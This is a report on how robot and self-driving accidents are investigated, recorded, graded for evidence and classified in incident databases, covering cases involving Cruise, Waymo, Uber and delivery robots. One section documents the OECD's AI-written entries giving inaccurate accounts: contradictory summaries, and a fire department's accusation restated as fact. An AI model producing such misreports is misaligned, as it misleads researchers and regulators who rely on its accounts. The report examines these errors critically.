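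The company's reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had the same gap. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes within a day of learning of them and update the report on the tenth day. The report must include a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement that it reached with Cruise in September 2024, sets out the sequence:

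| Date in 2023 | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Did it cover the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| October 3 | Video from before, during and after the crash | Yes |
| October 3, after the video | One-day report | No |
| October 11 | Ten-day report | No |
| November 3 | Updated report | Yes |

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested, according to an agency statement quoted by SFist (2024). California's vehicle regulator had already suspended Cruise's driverless taxis in late October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details about the driving system to four more reports, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

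The dragging changes what an engineer would try to fix. There might be little to improve if the taxi couldn't stop in time for someone thrown in front of it, but driving off with a person underneath is a defect that software can address. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash, according to Fortune (2023). NHTSA later closed its defect investigation because the recall dealt with the cars' behavior after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating.

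The AI Incident Database's *A Self-Driving Cruise Robot Taxi Reportedly Struck and Dragged a Pedestrian* mentions the dragging in both its title and its description. Three of its four press reports date from 2024 and contain the corrected story. The fourth is the Reuters article from the day after the crash. The description opens with the $8 million to $12 million settlement Cruise paid the pedestrian, but it doesn't explain why the taxi moved again. The entry also doesn't link to the consent order or the recall.

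The Cruise entry has the same machine-applied label as the Tempe entry, "lack of capability or robustness". The two failures have little in common, since Uber's software failed to predict a pedestrian's path before a collision, while Cruise's taxi made the wrong move after one. Someone searching for machines that injure people after an initial collision could not use the label to find the Cruise case.

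The correction depended on a video that a regulator could compare with the company's account. If there is no video of a robot accident, or no regulator is entitled to ask for it, the database may only ever contain the first account.

### A school bus in Austin

An NTSB investigation shows how hard it can be to tell a machine's mistake from a person's. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the agency's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past. Five ordinary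 passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

An editor who reads an accurate news report that a robotaxi illegally passed a school bus might reasonably blame the software, but the remote assistant's answer points to human error. Neither explanation is complete, because the robotaxi had already stopped correctly and its software still needed help to recognize flashing lights. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

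The assistant's mistake also may not explain the other cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Waymo said it had finished updating the software of all affected cars in November 2025. Most of the incidents happened after that, and on November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. To assess the fix, investigators need to know which software each car was running and whether a remote assistant was involved. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that a Senate investigation had also raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistants.

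Investigations of this depth are slow and rare. Koopman expects a full report on the Waymo school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The NTSB also chooses its cases. It investigated two Amazon delivery drones that hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025 (Unmanned Airspace, *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*), but when another Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Texas, it left the case to the aviation regulator (FLYING Magazine, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). The NTSB covers only transport, so it would not investigate a humanoid robot that injures someone at a trade show.

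### Five facts that a causal account needs

The three cases suggest a list of facts to look for before accepting an explanation of a robot accident. The right-hand column shows what the NTSB established about Tempe.

| Fact | Why it matters | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Was the machine autonomous or remotely operated? | Separates software errors from human ones | Autonomous, with an operator on board who was supposed to take over |
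| Which software version was it running? | Shows which other machines share the fault and whether an update has fixed it | Version 2018.071.3pl, also used in Uber's other Volvos of that model |
| What did the sensors and software log? | Shows whether the machine missed the person or detected them and responded wrongly | Detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but misjudged her path |
| What state was the safety stop in? | Shows whether a safeguard failed, was too slow or was switched off | Volvo's emergency braking off; Uber's own braking held back for one second |
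| What were the people doing? | Shows whether the design allowed for foreseeable behavior | Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk; the operator was looking at her phone |

AIID's one-sentence description of the Tempe crash gives only part of the first fact, that the car was in autonomous mode. The linked articles cover what the people were doing and some of what the software did. Even less information is available for most robots, because no agency has published a log.

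The published description of a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy in Xinjiang fits three explanations equally well. Someone may have been steering the robot by remote control and misjudged the distance. It may have been playing back a fixed martial-arts routine with no way to detect a child nearby. Or it may have lost its balance and thrown out a leg to recover. The first explanation would call for better operator training, the second for a sensor that halts the routine when someone comes close, and the third for changes to the balance software.

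In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, AIID editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) regard some uncertainty about causes as unavoidable. They note that reports on crashes of the same vehicle model often lack the technical details to distinguish one crash from another. Investigators and journalists may then group the crashes together, even if one car braked for no reason and another misread a stop sign.

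One of AIID's classification schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, lets annotators separate known technical causes from likely ones. By 2024 it covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. Its labels show uncertainty about a cause, but they can't make up for missing logs, because the annotators work from the same public reports as everyone else.

### Errors in AIM's machine-written entries

The language models that write AIM's entries can add errors. Each entry has a short summary and a separate explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. The OECD marks both as AI-generated and warns that they do not represent its official views.

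An entry's summary and explanation can describe different events. The summary in the OECD's May 2026 entry *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* is about sidewalk delivery robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics. It reports several injuries, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. The explanation below it is about humanoid robots, reports no actual harm and classifies the event as a hazard. Yet the entry lists physical injury among its harm types.

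The cause may be that AIM uses different models to write the summary and to classify the articles. An opinion piece about humanoids may have ended up in a cluster of stories about delivery robots, with the explanation based on that piece and the summary based on the rest. This is a guess, but whatever the cause, a researcher who relied on the explanation would count no injuries, while one who relied on the summary would count at least one.

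The OECD's February 2026 entry *Hyundai Motor Group Donates AI Firefighting Robots to Enhance Firefighter Safety* has a different fault. It describes the gift of four unmanned robots to South Korea's fire service. According to the entry's explanation, this meets the criteria for an AI incident because the robots have a direct link to "preventing injury or harm to people". The OECD's definition, however, requires an event that leads to harm. The summary may be accurate, but the entry counts a donation of safety equipment as a robot incident.

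Attribution can also disappear when a model rewrites a news story. The OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023) is about an event before the dragging. The source article's headline attributes the claim to the fire department, which said that two Cruise cars had blocked first responders and contributed to a victim's death. AIM's title presents the claim as fact, and the explanation strengthens it by stating that the cars' failure "directly led to" the harm. AIID's habit of writing "reportedly" and "allegedly" would have kept the distinction between claim and fact.

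These three entries drew attention because something in them looked wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often AIM makes mistakes. That would require comparing a random sample of entries with their source articles. The mismatch in the Los Angeles entry is easy to spot because the two passages contradict each other on the same page. The lost attribution is harder to notice because the title and explanation agree, and the error is visible only in comparison with the source, so readers need to check the articles for any case that matters.

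### A flight recorder for robots

Better editing cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they argue it would be unethical not to have one. They are mainly concerned with care robots, toys, automated vehicles and other robots that work among untrained people.

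The recorder would continuously store sensor readings, the AI's decisions and the control system's commands to the motors. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the team would also record joint positions, speech, the touchscreen display, battery level, internet connection and location. Every record would have a time stamp. The unit would be rugged enough to survive an accident and would overwrite its oldest data when full.

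How much data a recorder keeps affects which causes an investigator can find. Winfield and colleagues note that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while those in cars may keep only 30 seconds. In Tempe, a 30-second record would have covered Herzberg's entire approach but missed most of the operator's glances at her phone, which went on throughout the trip. The NTSB found those glances on Uber's own cameras. The list that Winfield's team proposed for Pepper also omits the software version and the state of an emergency stop. Both mattered in Tempe, so a standard based on the proposal would need to add them.

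The proposal also calls for investigators to collect recordings, witness statements and physical evidence, establish the facts, and then use a method called why-because analysis to graph the causes, including steps that should have happened but didn't. For each link in the graph, they would ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. AIID's editors ask a similar question only once, about the AI system as a whole.

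Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with a care robot, climbs on a chair, falls and is too weak to call out loudly. The robot does not raise the alarm and is wandering around the apartment when a neighbor finds her. A news story might well blame the robot.

The imaginary investigators find that the robot had nothing to do with Rose's fall, and they look separately at why it failed to raise the alarm. Its black box shows that its connection to the home's central hub had dropped out repeatedly in the previous 24 hours, including when Rose fell, and that its sensors were producing faulty data. A cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The robot had asked Rose several times for help with its connection, but she probably didn't understand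 the problem.

Rose had also forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet. Under the investigators' test, wearing it would have made no difference, because its signal also went through the hub. Their first recommendation is a backup connection that doesn't depend on the home's Wi-Fi, and their fifth is to remind Rose about the bracelet. Without the recorder, they would have known about the forgotten bracelet but not about the failing connection.

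In 2020 the team planned to develop the idea in a five-year program called RoboTIPS. It intended to publish open-source designs for a hardware recorder and a software version, and to stage three mock accidents with real robots and volunteers playing victims, witnesses and investigators. It hoped separate industry standards would follow for vehicles, healthcare robots and toys.

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that European rules now require recorders in cars with higher levels of automation. But these recorders don't capture detailed information about where and when a crash happened, how the vehicles moved or what was happening around them. They would therefore not explain a crash like the one in Tempe, where the explanation depended on how the software classified a person from one moment to the next.

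Companies often have richer data but keep it private. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of autonomous vehicle companies who work with records of crashes and near misses. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The data is expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company improves its driving software, so even sharing it between teams within a company can be contentious. Better sharing tools would do little to change those incentives.

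A recorder therefore helps the public only if someone outside the company can read it and publish the findings. In Tempe, Uber gave the NTSB its logs and videos, and the NTSB published a second-by-second account. Winfield and colleagues left open who would do this for a robot in someone's home. They pointed out in 2020 that Rose's family would have had to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and that the manufacturer might not have had the means to find out what went wrong.

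## How can the strength of the evidence be graded?

An accident report usually makes several claims at once, and the evidence for one can be much stronger than for another. A video may prove that a robot hit a visitor but leave open whether its software, a remote operator or a broken joint moved the arm. It therefore makes sense to give two evidence grades, one for whether the event happened and one for whether the machine's own control caused it. (An evidence grade is a label for how well the evidence supports a claim.)

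Severity is separate from the strength of the evidence. A security robot's fall into a fountain in Washington is well documented but hurt nobody, while AIID has only one press report on the death of a worker at a car parts plant in India. A single score that combined severity with certainty might put both accidents in the middle of the scale, and readers couldn't tell them apart.

### What the databases' own labels mean

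Editors at the AI Incident Database express doubt mainly through wording, which doesn't separate strong evidence from weak. In the title of *Incident 1440* (2026), a delivery robot "reportedly" became stuck on railroad tracks in Miami before a train struck it. The collision is on video, but an editor could use the same word for an event that only one person claims to have seen.

Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the database's core method does not explicitly address uncertainty, which they leave to the classification schemes that annotators apply afterwards. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, annotators who label a cause as known or potential also record their reasoning and the passage they relied on. A later editor can check the reasoning and upgrade or downgrade the label. However, annotators use these labels only to grade explanations of a failure, and they assume that the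 failure itself occurred.

Paeth and colleagues also distinguish facts unavailable to an editor, such as a log that a company keeps private, from facts that nobody can obtain, perhaps because the machine never recorded them or someone destroyed the record. A useful label would show which applies, since waiting for a record is only worthwhile if it exists.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker gives each AIID incident a confidence rating. According to Mylius, it reflects whether the reports contained enough information for the language model to classify the incident reliably. It doesn't grade the strength of the evidence, so a detailed but false story could get a higher rating than a true one-line notice. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the human reviewers in the tracker's 2026 pilot study also had to rely only on the raw reports. Their agreement with the model would suggest that both read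 the reports in the same way, but it can't show that the reports are true.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View* displays the confidence rating alongside a severity rating, which the model assigns in a separate step. In that step, the model receives only structured details of the harm, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Mylius's spot checks still suggested that about 20 percent of severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's. He traced some of the larger disagreements to sparse or inconsistent reports, so weak evidence also makes the severity rating less reliable.

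The MIT AI Risk Initiative's lowest severity level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so an accident after which nobody checked for injuries can get the same rating as one shown to have hurt nobody. Failure-First's Embodied AI Incident Severity Index, which covers 38 incidents, also rates severity rather than the strength of the evidence. It relies on a single analyst, and nobody has measured whether other raters would agree with the scores.

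### Drug safety's scale for single cases

Drug safety has a more suitable scheme for judging causes. If a patient develops a rash after taking a new medicine, a doctor may be sure of the rash but unsure whether the medicine caused it. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) reviews the separate scales for cause, severity and preventability. One of the two most common scales for cause is WHO-UMC, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a drug safety center in Sweden.

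Assessors ask whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the reaction, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the reaction returned when the patient took it again. They then choose one of six categories, which the right-hand column below adapts to robots.

| WHO-UMC category | Drug reaction | Robot accident |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains it, and stopping the drug had the expected effect; the reaction returns on a second exposure if a test is needed | Logs show that the software commanded the movement, nothing else explains it, and engineers can reproduce it |
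| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping | Software was in control, other causes are unlikely, and the behavior stopped after a software change |
| Possible | Timing fits, but another illness or drug could explain it | Software may have been in control, but an operator, a broken part or a bystander could explain it |
| Unlikely | Timing fits poorly, and other causes are plausible | An operator, a broken part or a bystander explains it better |
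| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it | Logs exist, but nobody outside the company has examined them |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | Accounts conflict, and the robot kept no log |

The two bottom categories match Paeth and colleagues' distinction between unavailable and unobtainable facts. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, the scale is a practical tool for single case reports and also takes account of how well the case was documented.

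Giving a patient the drug again can be dangerous, and assessors can call a cause probable without doing so. The equivalent test is easier with robots. Engineers can put a dummy where the person stood and run the same software, or replay the recorded sensor data through it. They need the logs and the exact software version.

The other common scale, Naranjo's, would work less well for robots. Assessors answer ten questions with "yes", "no" or "do not know" and add up the points. They rate the drug as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4 and doubtful if it is 0. Because "do not know" scores zero, a case with no information is rated doubtful, just like a case with good evidence against the drug. Robot entries have so many unknowns that many would be rated doubtful for this reason.

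One weakness of WHO-UMC is that assessors can disagree. Manjhi and colleagues cite a study that found strong agreement, but they add that assessments can differ when information is incomplete or ambiguous. In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions detected in a Brazilian hospital*, a preprint, three health professionals independently judged 90 reactions in 64 patients and reached only slight agreement. Anyone who adapts the scale to robots should therefore record the reasons for each grade, as annotators already do in the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme.

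### Schemes for totals and bodies of evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is probably the best-known evidence scale in medicine, and more than 120 organizations endorse or use it. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that a true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. Reviewers consider all the studies on an outcome together and rate the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, and the scale isn't meant for single cases.

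Under GRADE, randomized trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down if, for example, the studies are biased, their results are imprecise or inconsistent, or unfavorable studies have probably gone unpublished. They can mark it up if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. A team could use GRADE to grade the evidence that barriers at robot shows reduce injuries, but not the evidence that a particular robot's software made it kick a boy. If the team relied on news-based databases, it would have to mark the evidence down, because shows without accidents rarely make the news.

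Mengesha and colleagues follow GRADE's practice of using plain labels for certainty where precise statistics aren't feasible. Their four tiers grade estimates of total harm and of exposure. Suppose someone wants to know how many spectators humanoid robots injured last year:

- **Tier 1, direct measurement.** An authoritative source gives the total, such as a register to which every organizer must report injuries.
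- **Tier 2, proxies.** An analyst combines partial sources, perhaps the number of shows and the injury rate in a sample of insurance claims. Incident databases supply a minimum.
- **Tier 3, expert judgment.** No public figures support even a rough estimate, so experts give a plausible range.
- **Tier 4, abstention.** The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude, so the analyst gives no estimate.

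An expert range of 20 to 1,000 injuries would stay in Tier 3, because the top is 50 times the bottom, which is less than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). A range of 5 to 1,000 spans a factor of 200 and would lead to abstention. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding, because regulators learn from it that nobody can yet give even a rough total.

A result deserves no more confidence than its weakest input. If analysts divide an exact count of injuries by a guess at how many hours the robots performed, the injury rate is no more reliable than the guess. Mengesha and colleagues also let analysts state how far off each estimate might be. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, they judged that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two either way, so their estimate of 4 million bad conversations in 2025 had a range of 2 million to 8 million. They used a factor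 of 1.5 for exposure.

They then drew random values from these ranges many times. About 59 percent of the draws matched their main finding that use rose while harm per conversation fell. In about 10 percent both rose, and in the rest at least one trend was too flat to classify. These percentages depend on the factors of 2 and 1.5, which were rough judgments, but they show what "medium confidence" meant much more clearly than the words alone.

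A total can belong in a high tier even if some of the reports behind it are inaccurate. For example, Cruise's first written reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but they would still have correctly added one crash to any count.

### Grading four robot incidents

The WHO-UMC scale starts from a reaction that a doctor has often seen in person. Reports in a robot database may have no such witness, so the database also needs a scale for the evidence that the event happened. Three levels are enough for a simple version. An event is *confirmed* if a video, a machine log or an official record shows it, *reported* if news accounts describe it without such a record, and *alleged* if the claim comes from one side of a dispute.

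The table grades four incidents using this scale and the WHO-UMC categories, based on their database entries and, for the lawsuit, press coverage. The grades are provisional, and harm is listed in a separate column so that it doesn't affect them.

| Incident | Claim | Did it happen? | Did the machine's control cause it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI lawsuit, 2025 | A malfunctioning humanoid gashed a refrigerator door | Alleged | Conditional | Property damage |
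| Festival in Tianjin, 2025 | A humanoid lunged at a visitor | Reported | Possible | No injury reported |
| Shopping mall in Shaanxi, 2026 | A humanoid hit a child in the face | Reported | Possible | Injury, severity unclear |
| Railroad in Miami, 2026 | A delivery robot stalled on the tracks and a train destroyed it | Confirmed | Possible | Loss of the robot |

The grade for the Figure AI lawsuit depends on which claim is being graded. Robert Gruendel, the engineer who warned about skull fractures, was the company's head of product safety. He sued in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The court record confirms that he sued, but not that his allegations are true. According to Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint states that, in testing, a robot produced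 more than enough force to fracture a skull. Repeating the measurement could check this claim about what the robot can do. The OECD labels the lawsuit an AI incident, although it notes that the harm "has not yet occurred".

The physical event in the table is an alleged malfunction, reported by Notebookcheck, in which a robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI denies Gruendel's claims and says it fired him for poor performance, according to the news aggregator Allmind AI. A dated photograph of the door and sworn testimony from a colleague would strengthen the claim that this happened, and the robot's log could confirm it. Proof that something else damaged the door would refute it.

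The grade for the cause is conditional because the lawsuit could force the company to hand over records. A log of an unexpected motor command would raise the grade to probable, and evidence that an engineer was steering the robot would lower it to unlikely. A ruling against Gruendel wouldn't necessarily change either grade, because the court might decide the case on employment law without examining the door.

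According to the OECD's entry, a Unitree H1 humanoid at a festival in Tianjin "attacked" a visitor who had held out a hand to shake. The word implies an intention that nobody has shown. The entry also attributes the event to a "programming or sensor error", which are two different faults, without naming anyone who diagnosed either. The robot might equally have stumbled, or an operator might have given it the wrong command.

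Uncut footage would confirm the event, though it might show a stumble rather than a lunge. An investigator would need a log that ruled out an operator's command and a mechanical fault to raise the grade for the cause to probable. A record of an operator's command at that moment would lower the grade to unlikely. The entry lists physical injury as a type of harm, so a search for injuries would return this case even though no injury was reported.

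The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* states that a robot dancing at a shopping mall failed to detect a child, struck the child with its arm and continued its routine. It attributes the incident to inadequate safety measures and an "AI malfunction". A medical record or a statement from the mall would confirm the event and show how serious the injury was. If the mall denied it and no witness came forward, the event's grade would drop to "alleged".

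If the organizer confirmed that the robot was playing back a stored dance, the cause would rise to probable, because the program would have moved the arm. But this would also weaken the claim of a malfunction, because the robot would have performed the dance exactly as programmed, with no system for detecting people that could have failed. The fault would then lie in the decision to let it dance within reach of children. Evidence that someone was steering the arm would lower the cause to unlikely.

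The railroad event in Miami is the best documented of the four. It is on video, and the robot's operator, Coco Robotics, has acknowledged it. The robot had stood on the tracks for about 15 minutes before the train came. This grade would be seriously weakened only if the video proved to be fake or to show another event, which the company's statement makes very unlikely.

The cause is much less clear. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure", whereas a language model labelled the AI Incident Database entry with AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Coco has more information than the model had, but it has an interest in protecting its software's reputation. A motor fault in the robot's log would lower the grade for an AI cause to unlikely, while a log showing working motors and software that kept the robot stopped would raise it to probable. A hardware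 failure would still not explain why nobody removed the robot or stopped the train in those 15 minutes.

Three of the four causes are graded "possible", as were 52 percent of the reactions in the Brazilian preprint. Assessors tend to choose this grade when the timing fits and little else is known, so their reasons are often more useful than the grade itself. An investigator reading those reasons would know to ask for the motor log in the Miami case and to ask how the robot was controlled in the Shaanxi case.

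### Keeping weak reports as early warnings

Critics can object that grading will lead people to ignore early warnings, because the first report of a new kind of failure often has little evidence behind it. A filter that showed only confirmed events with at least a probable cause would hide all four incidents above. It would also hide Gruendel's warning about skull fractures, possibly until a robot caused one. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method will not identify new ways AI causes harm, because an analyst has to define a kind of harm before estimating how much of it there is.

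The objection is a good reason to keep weak reports, but a database can still label them as weak. Drug safety monitoring depends on keeping such reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre typically needs more than one case report to identify a safety signal, so discarding the first weak report would make the next one harder to interpret. Once several similar cases have accumulated, the center judges them together using criteria for causation that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965.

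A little arithmetic shows why weak reports can be valuable together. Suppose that five reports describe the same fault in one model of robot, and that each has a 30 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83 percent.

If all five come from the same video clip, however, they count as one report, and the chance stays at 30 percent. The three OECD entries from May 2025 about humanoids thrashing during tests may be such a case. A label should therefore give a report's original source as well as its grade, so that readers don't mistake repetition for confirmation.

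Weak evidence can also justify cheap actions. In GRADE, low-certainty evidence leads to conditional recommendations rather than none, according to HIFA's *BMJ* digest of papers on the method. The organizer of a robot show could reasonably put up a barrier on the Shaanxi report alone, since a barrier costs little and would help whether the robot was malfunctioning or following its program. A manufacturer would want much better evidence of a software fault before recalling every robot of that model.

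Paeth and colleagues make a similar case for incident reporting in general, noting that uncertainty hasn't stopped it in aviation or cybersecurity. But a label such as "alleged" protects readers only if it stays attached to the claim. The OECD's language model had already turned a fire department's accusation against Cruise into a statement of fact, and it could drop the label in the same way. Grades also need dates, because later evidence can change them, as the full video of the Cruise crash would have done.

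## How do the categories change what we see?

Most people will filter an incident database by category rather than read thousands of entries, so what they find depends on how somebody labeled each incident.

Two crashes in Chicago show how much the labels can hide. On March 22, 2026, a delivery robot from Serve Robotics drove into a glass bus shelter in the West Town neighborhood. Two days later, a robot from Coco Robotics, the company whose robot had stalled on the tracks in Miami, smashed another shelter in Old Town. Neither crash injured anyone.

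The crashes looked alike, but the companies explained them differently in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania news story from May. Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at once, and the company made its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco said that dull weather had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had then decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter. It insisted that this "was not a sensor malfunction" and gave its operators more training. As in Miami, Coco did not fault its software, but this time it faulted an employee.

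The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) includes Serve's explanation. The entry on Coco, *Incident 1568* (2026), doesn't mention the operator. An editor created the entry in July, two months after Coco explained the crash, but its only source is an article from the day after the crash, so it still describes Coco as investigating. It lists perception and navigation systems among the technology involved. Anyone searching the database for failures of remote operation would probably miss it.

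### What each taxonomy is for

The research center CSET has produced two taxonomies for AIID. Annotators applied the first to about 100 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. They recorded how severe the harm was, how independently the system worked and what kind of hardware it was part of. Sixteen incidents involved a vehicle or mobile robot, and 66 involved only software. Annotators could also choose among three causes within the AI system. "Specification" means the system's behavior didn't match what its designers or operators wanted. "Robustness" means it acted unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs, and "assurance" means people couldn't adequately monitor or control it.

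CSET's second version focuses on harm, so that different groups can monitor it comparably. It requires a harm, someone or something that suffers it, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Annotator 1* explains that annotators can answer "maybe" if the link to the AI is unclear. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so no accident from 2026 has its labels.

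The AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (*GMF*) is the one meant for analyzing causes. Annotators connect a system's purpose with the methods it uses and the technical faults that probably explain the failure.

AIID's machine-applied labels come from MIT's taxonomy, which is based on a review of published lists of AI risks. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT*, the taxonomy has seven domains and 23 subdomains. These range from fraud to the welfare of AI systems, and most will never apply to a robot accident. Three further labels cover the main cause (AI, human or other), the intent, and whether the event came before or after deployment.

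AIM's language models label each event with the OECD policy principles at stake, the industry, the affected groups, the type of harm, the business function and the task the AI was performing. These labels are useful to an official who wants to find, for example, every case of property damage in logistics.

The table applies all five schemes to the Coco crash. AIID's entry had no taxonomy labels as of August 2026, so the CSET, GMF and MIT rows are a worked exercise based on those schemes' published definitions. The AIM row gives the actual labels from the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026).

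| Taxonomy | Based on the first news reports | Based on Coco's later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, first version | Mobile robot, high autonomy, robustness failure | Medium or low autonomy; robustness and perhaps assurance |
| CSET, second version | Tangible harm, linked to an AI system | Tangible harm; link to the AI perhaps "maybe" |
| GMF | Likely failure to detect glass | Detection problem better supported; no obvious place for the operator's decision |
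| MIT | Lack of capability or robustness; main cause AI | Probably the same subdomain; main cause arguably human |
| AIM | Safety and accountability; property harm; object detection and "goal-driven organisation" | No change |

Even the severity of the crash is open to interpretation. The first version of the CSET taxonomy counts limited property damage as minor harm but a near injury as moderate. A coder would have to decide whether anybody was close enough to the flying glass to count as nearly injured, and the AIID entry doesn't settle that.

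AIM has a second entry on the Chicago crashes, and its labels differ. Both entries have the principle of safety, but the first adds accountability and the second, the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), adds robustness. The second also swaps "goal-driven organisation" for planning. A search for robustness failures would therefore return one entry and a search for accountability the other, although both cover the same events in Chicago. (The second also includes a crash in Valence.)

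The second entry's summary lists the cause as "failures in the robots' AI navigation systems". But in the week of the crashes, Coco was still investigating and Serve was still reviewing what had happened, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. A researcher who used AIM to find navigation failures would count the Coco crash because of a machine-written guess.

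### One label for very different faults

"Lack of capability or robustness" is the most common MIT subdomain in the AI Incident Database (AIID). It covers systems that fail to work reliably or effectively under varying conditions, which describes nearly any accident with a machine. In the AIID's published totals, 253 of 988 classified incidents had this label. The wider domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", had 261. The subdomain label therefore adds almost no information to the domain label, because 97 percent of the domain's incidents have the same one.

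At least four different faults could send a delivery robot through a bus shelter:

| Fault | What happens at the shelter | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensors miss the glass | An ultrasonic sensor, since sound doesn't pass through glass |
| Planning | The robot detects the glass but chooses a route through it | A change to the route-planning software |
| Braking | The robot decides to stop but brakes too late | Stronger brakes or a lower speed |
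| Remote operation | A person steers the robot through the shelter | Training, or software that overrides the command |

Under MIT's definitions, a coder could put all four under "lack of capability or robustness". The label for the main cause might single out the remote operator, but it wouldn't distinguish the other three from each other. This is a practical problem because the failures need different fixes, and an ultrasonic sensor won't help a robot with weak brakes.

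The same label covers three incidents that have little in common: the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the robot on the tracks in Miami.

The broad domains in MIT's taxonomy are enough for a policymaker who may want to know whether AIID contains more cases of misuse than of malfunction. Separate categories for brakes and sensors would clutter a database mostly about deepfakes and chatbots. But engineers need a second, more detailed layer of labels, and GMF, the scheme closest to providing one, covers only a minority of incidents.

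### How engineers classify robot bugs

Software engineers have worked out much finer categories. In *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 robot projects with public code. They started with 6,813 issues and requests for changes and 17,127 recorded code changes, then kept only bugs with harmful effects that they could reproduce or that were documented in clear videos or images.

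The team gave each bug three labels. The symptom is what an observer would notice, such as a software crash or a jittering arm. The cause is the mistake in the code, and the module is the part of the software that contains it. The team found 15 symptoms, 18 causes and 13 modules, and counted how often each cause occurred in each module.

Collisions show why it helps to keep these labels separate. Forty-two bugs had the symptom "conflicts and collisions", but they had 12 causes and were spread over eight modules. The most common cause, with 16 bugs, was incorrect assignment, where the program gave a variable the wrong value. For example, if a robot starts with the wrong value for its own position, it may swing its arm into a table that it has located correctly.

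Only seven of the 42 collision bugs had causes that Liao and colleagues considered specific to AI-driven robots, such as unreliable output from an AI model. The other 35 came from mistakes that programmers make in all kinds of software. An editor who sees a robot hit something and lists its AI perception as the technology involved could easily be wrong, even if the robot uses AI.

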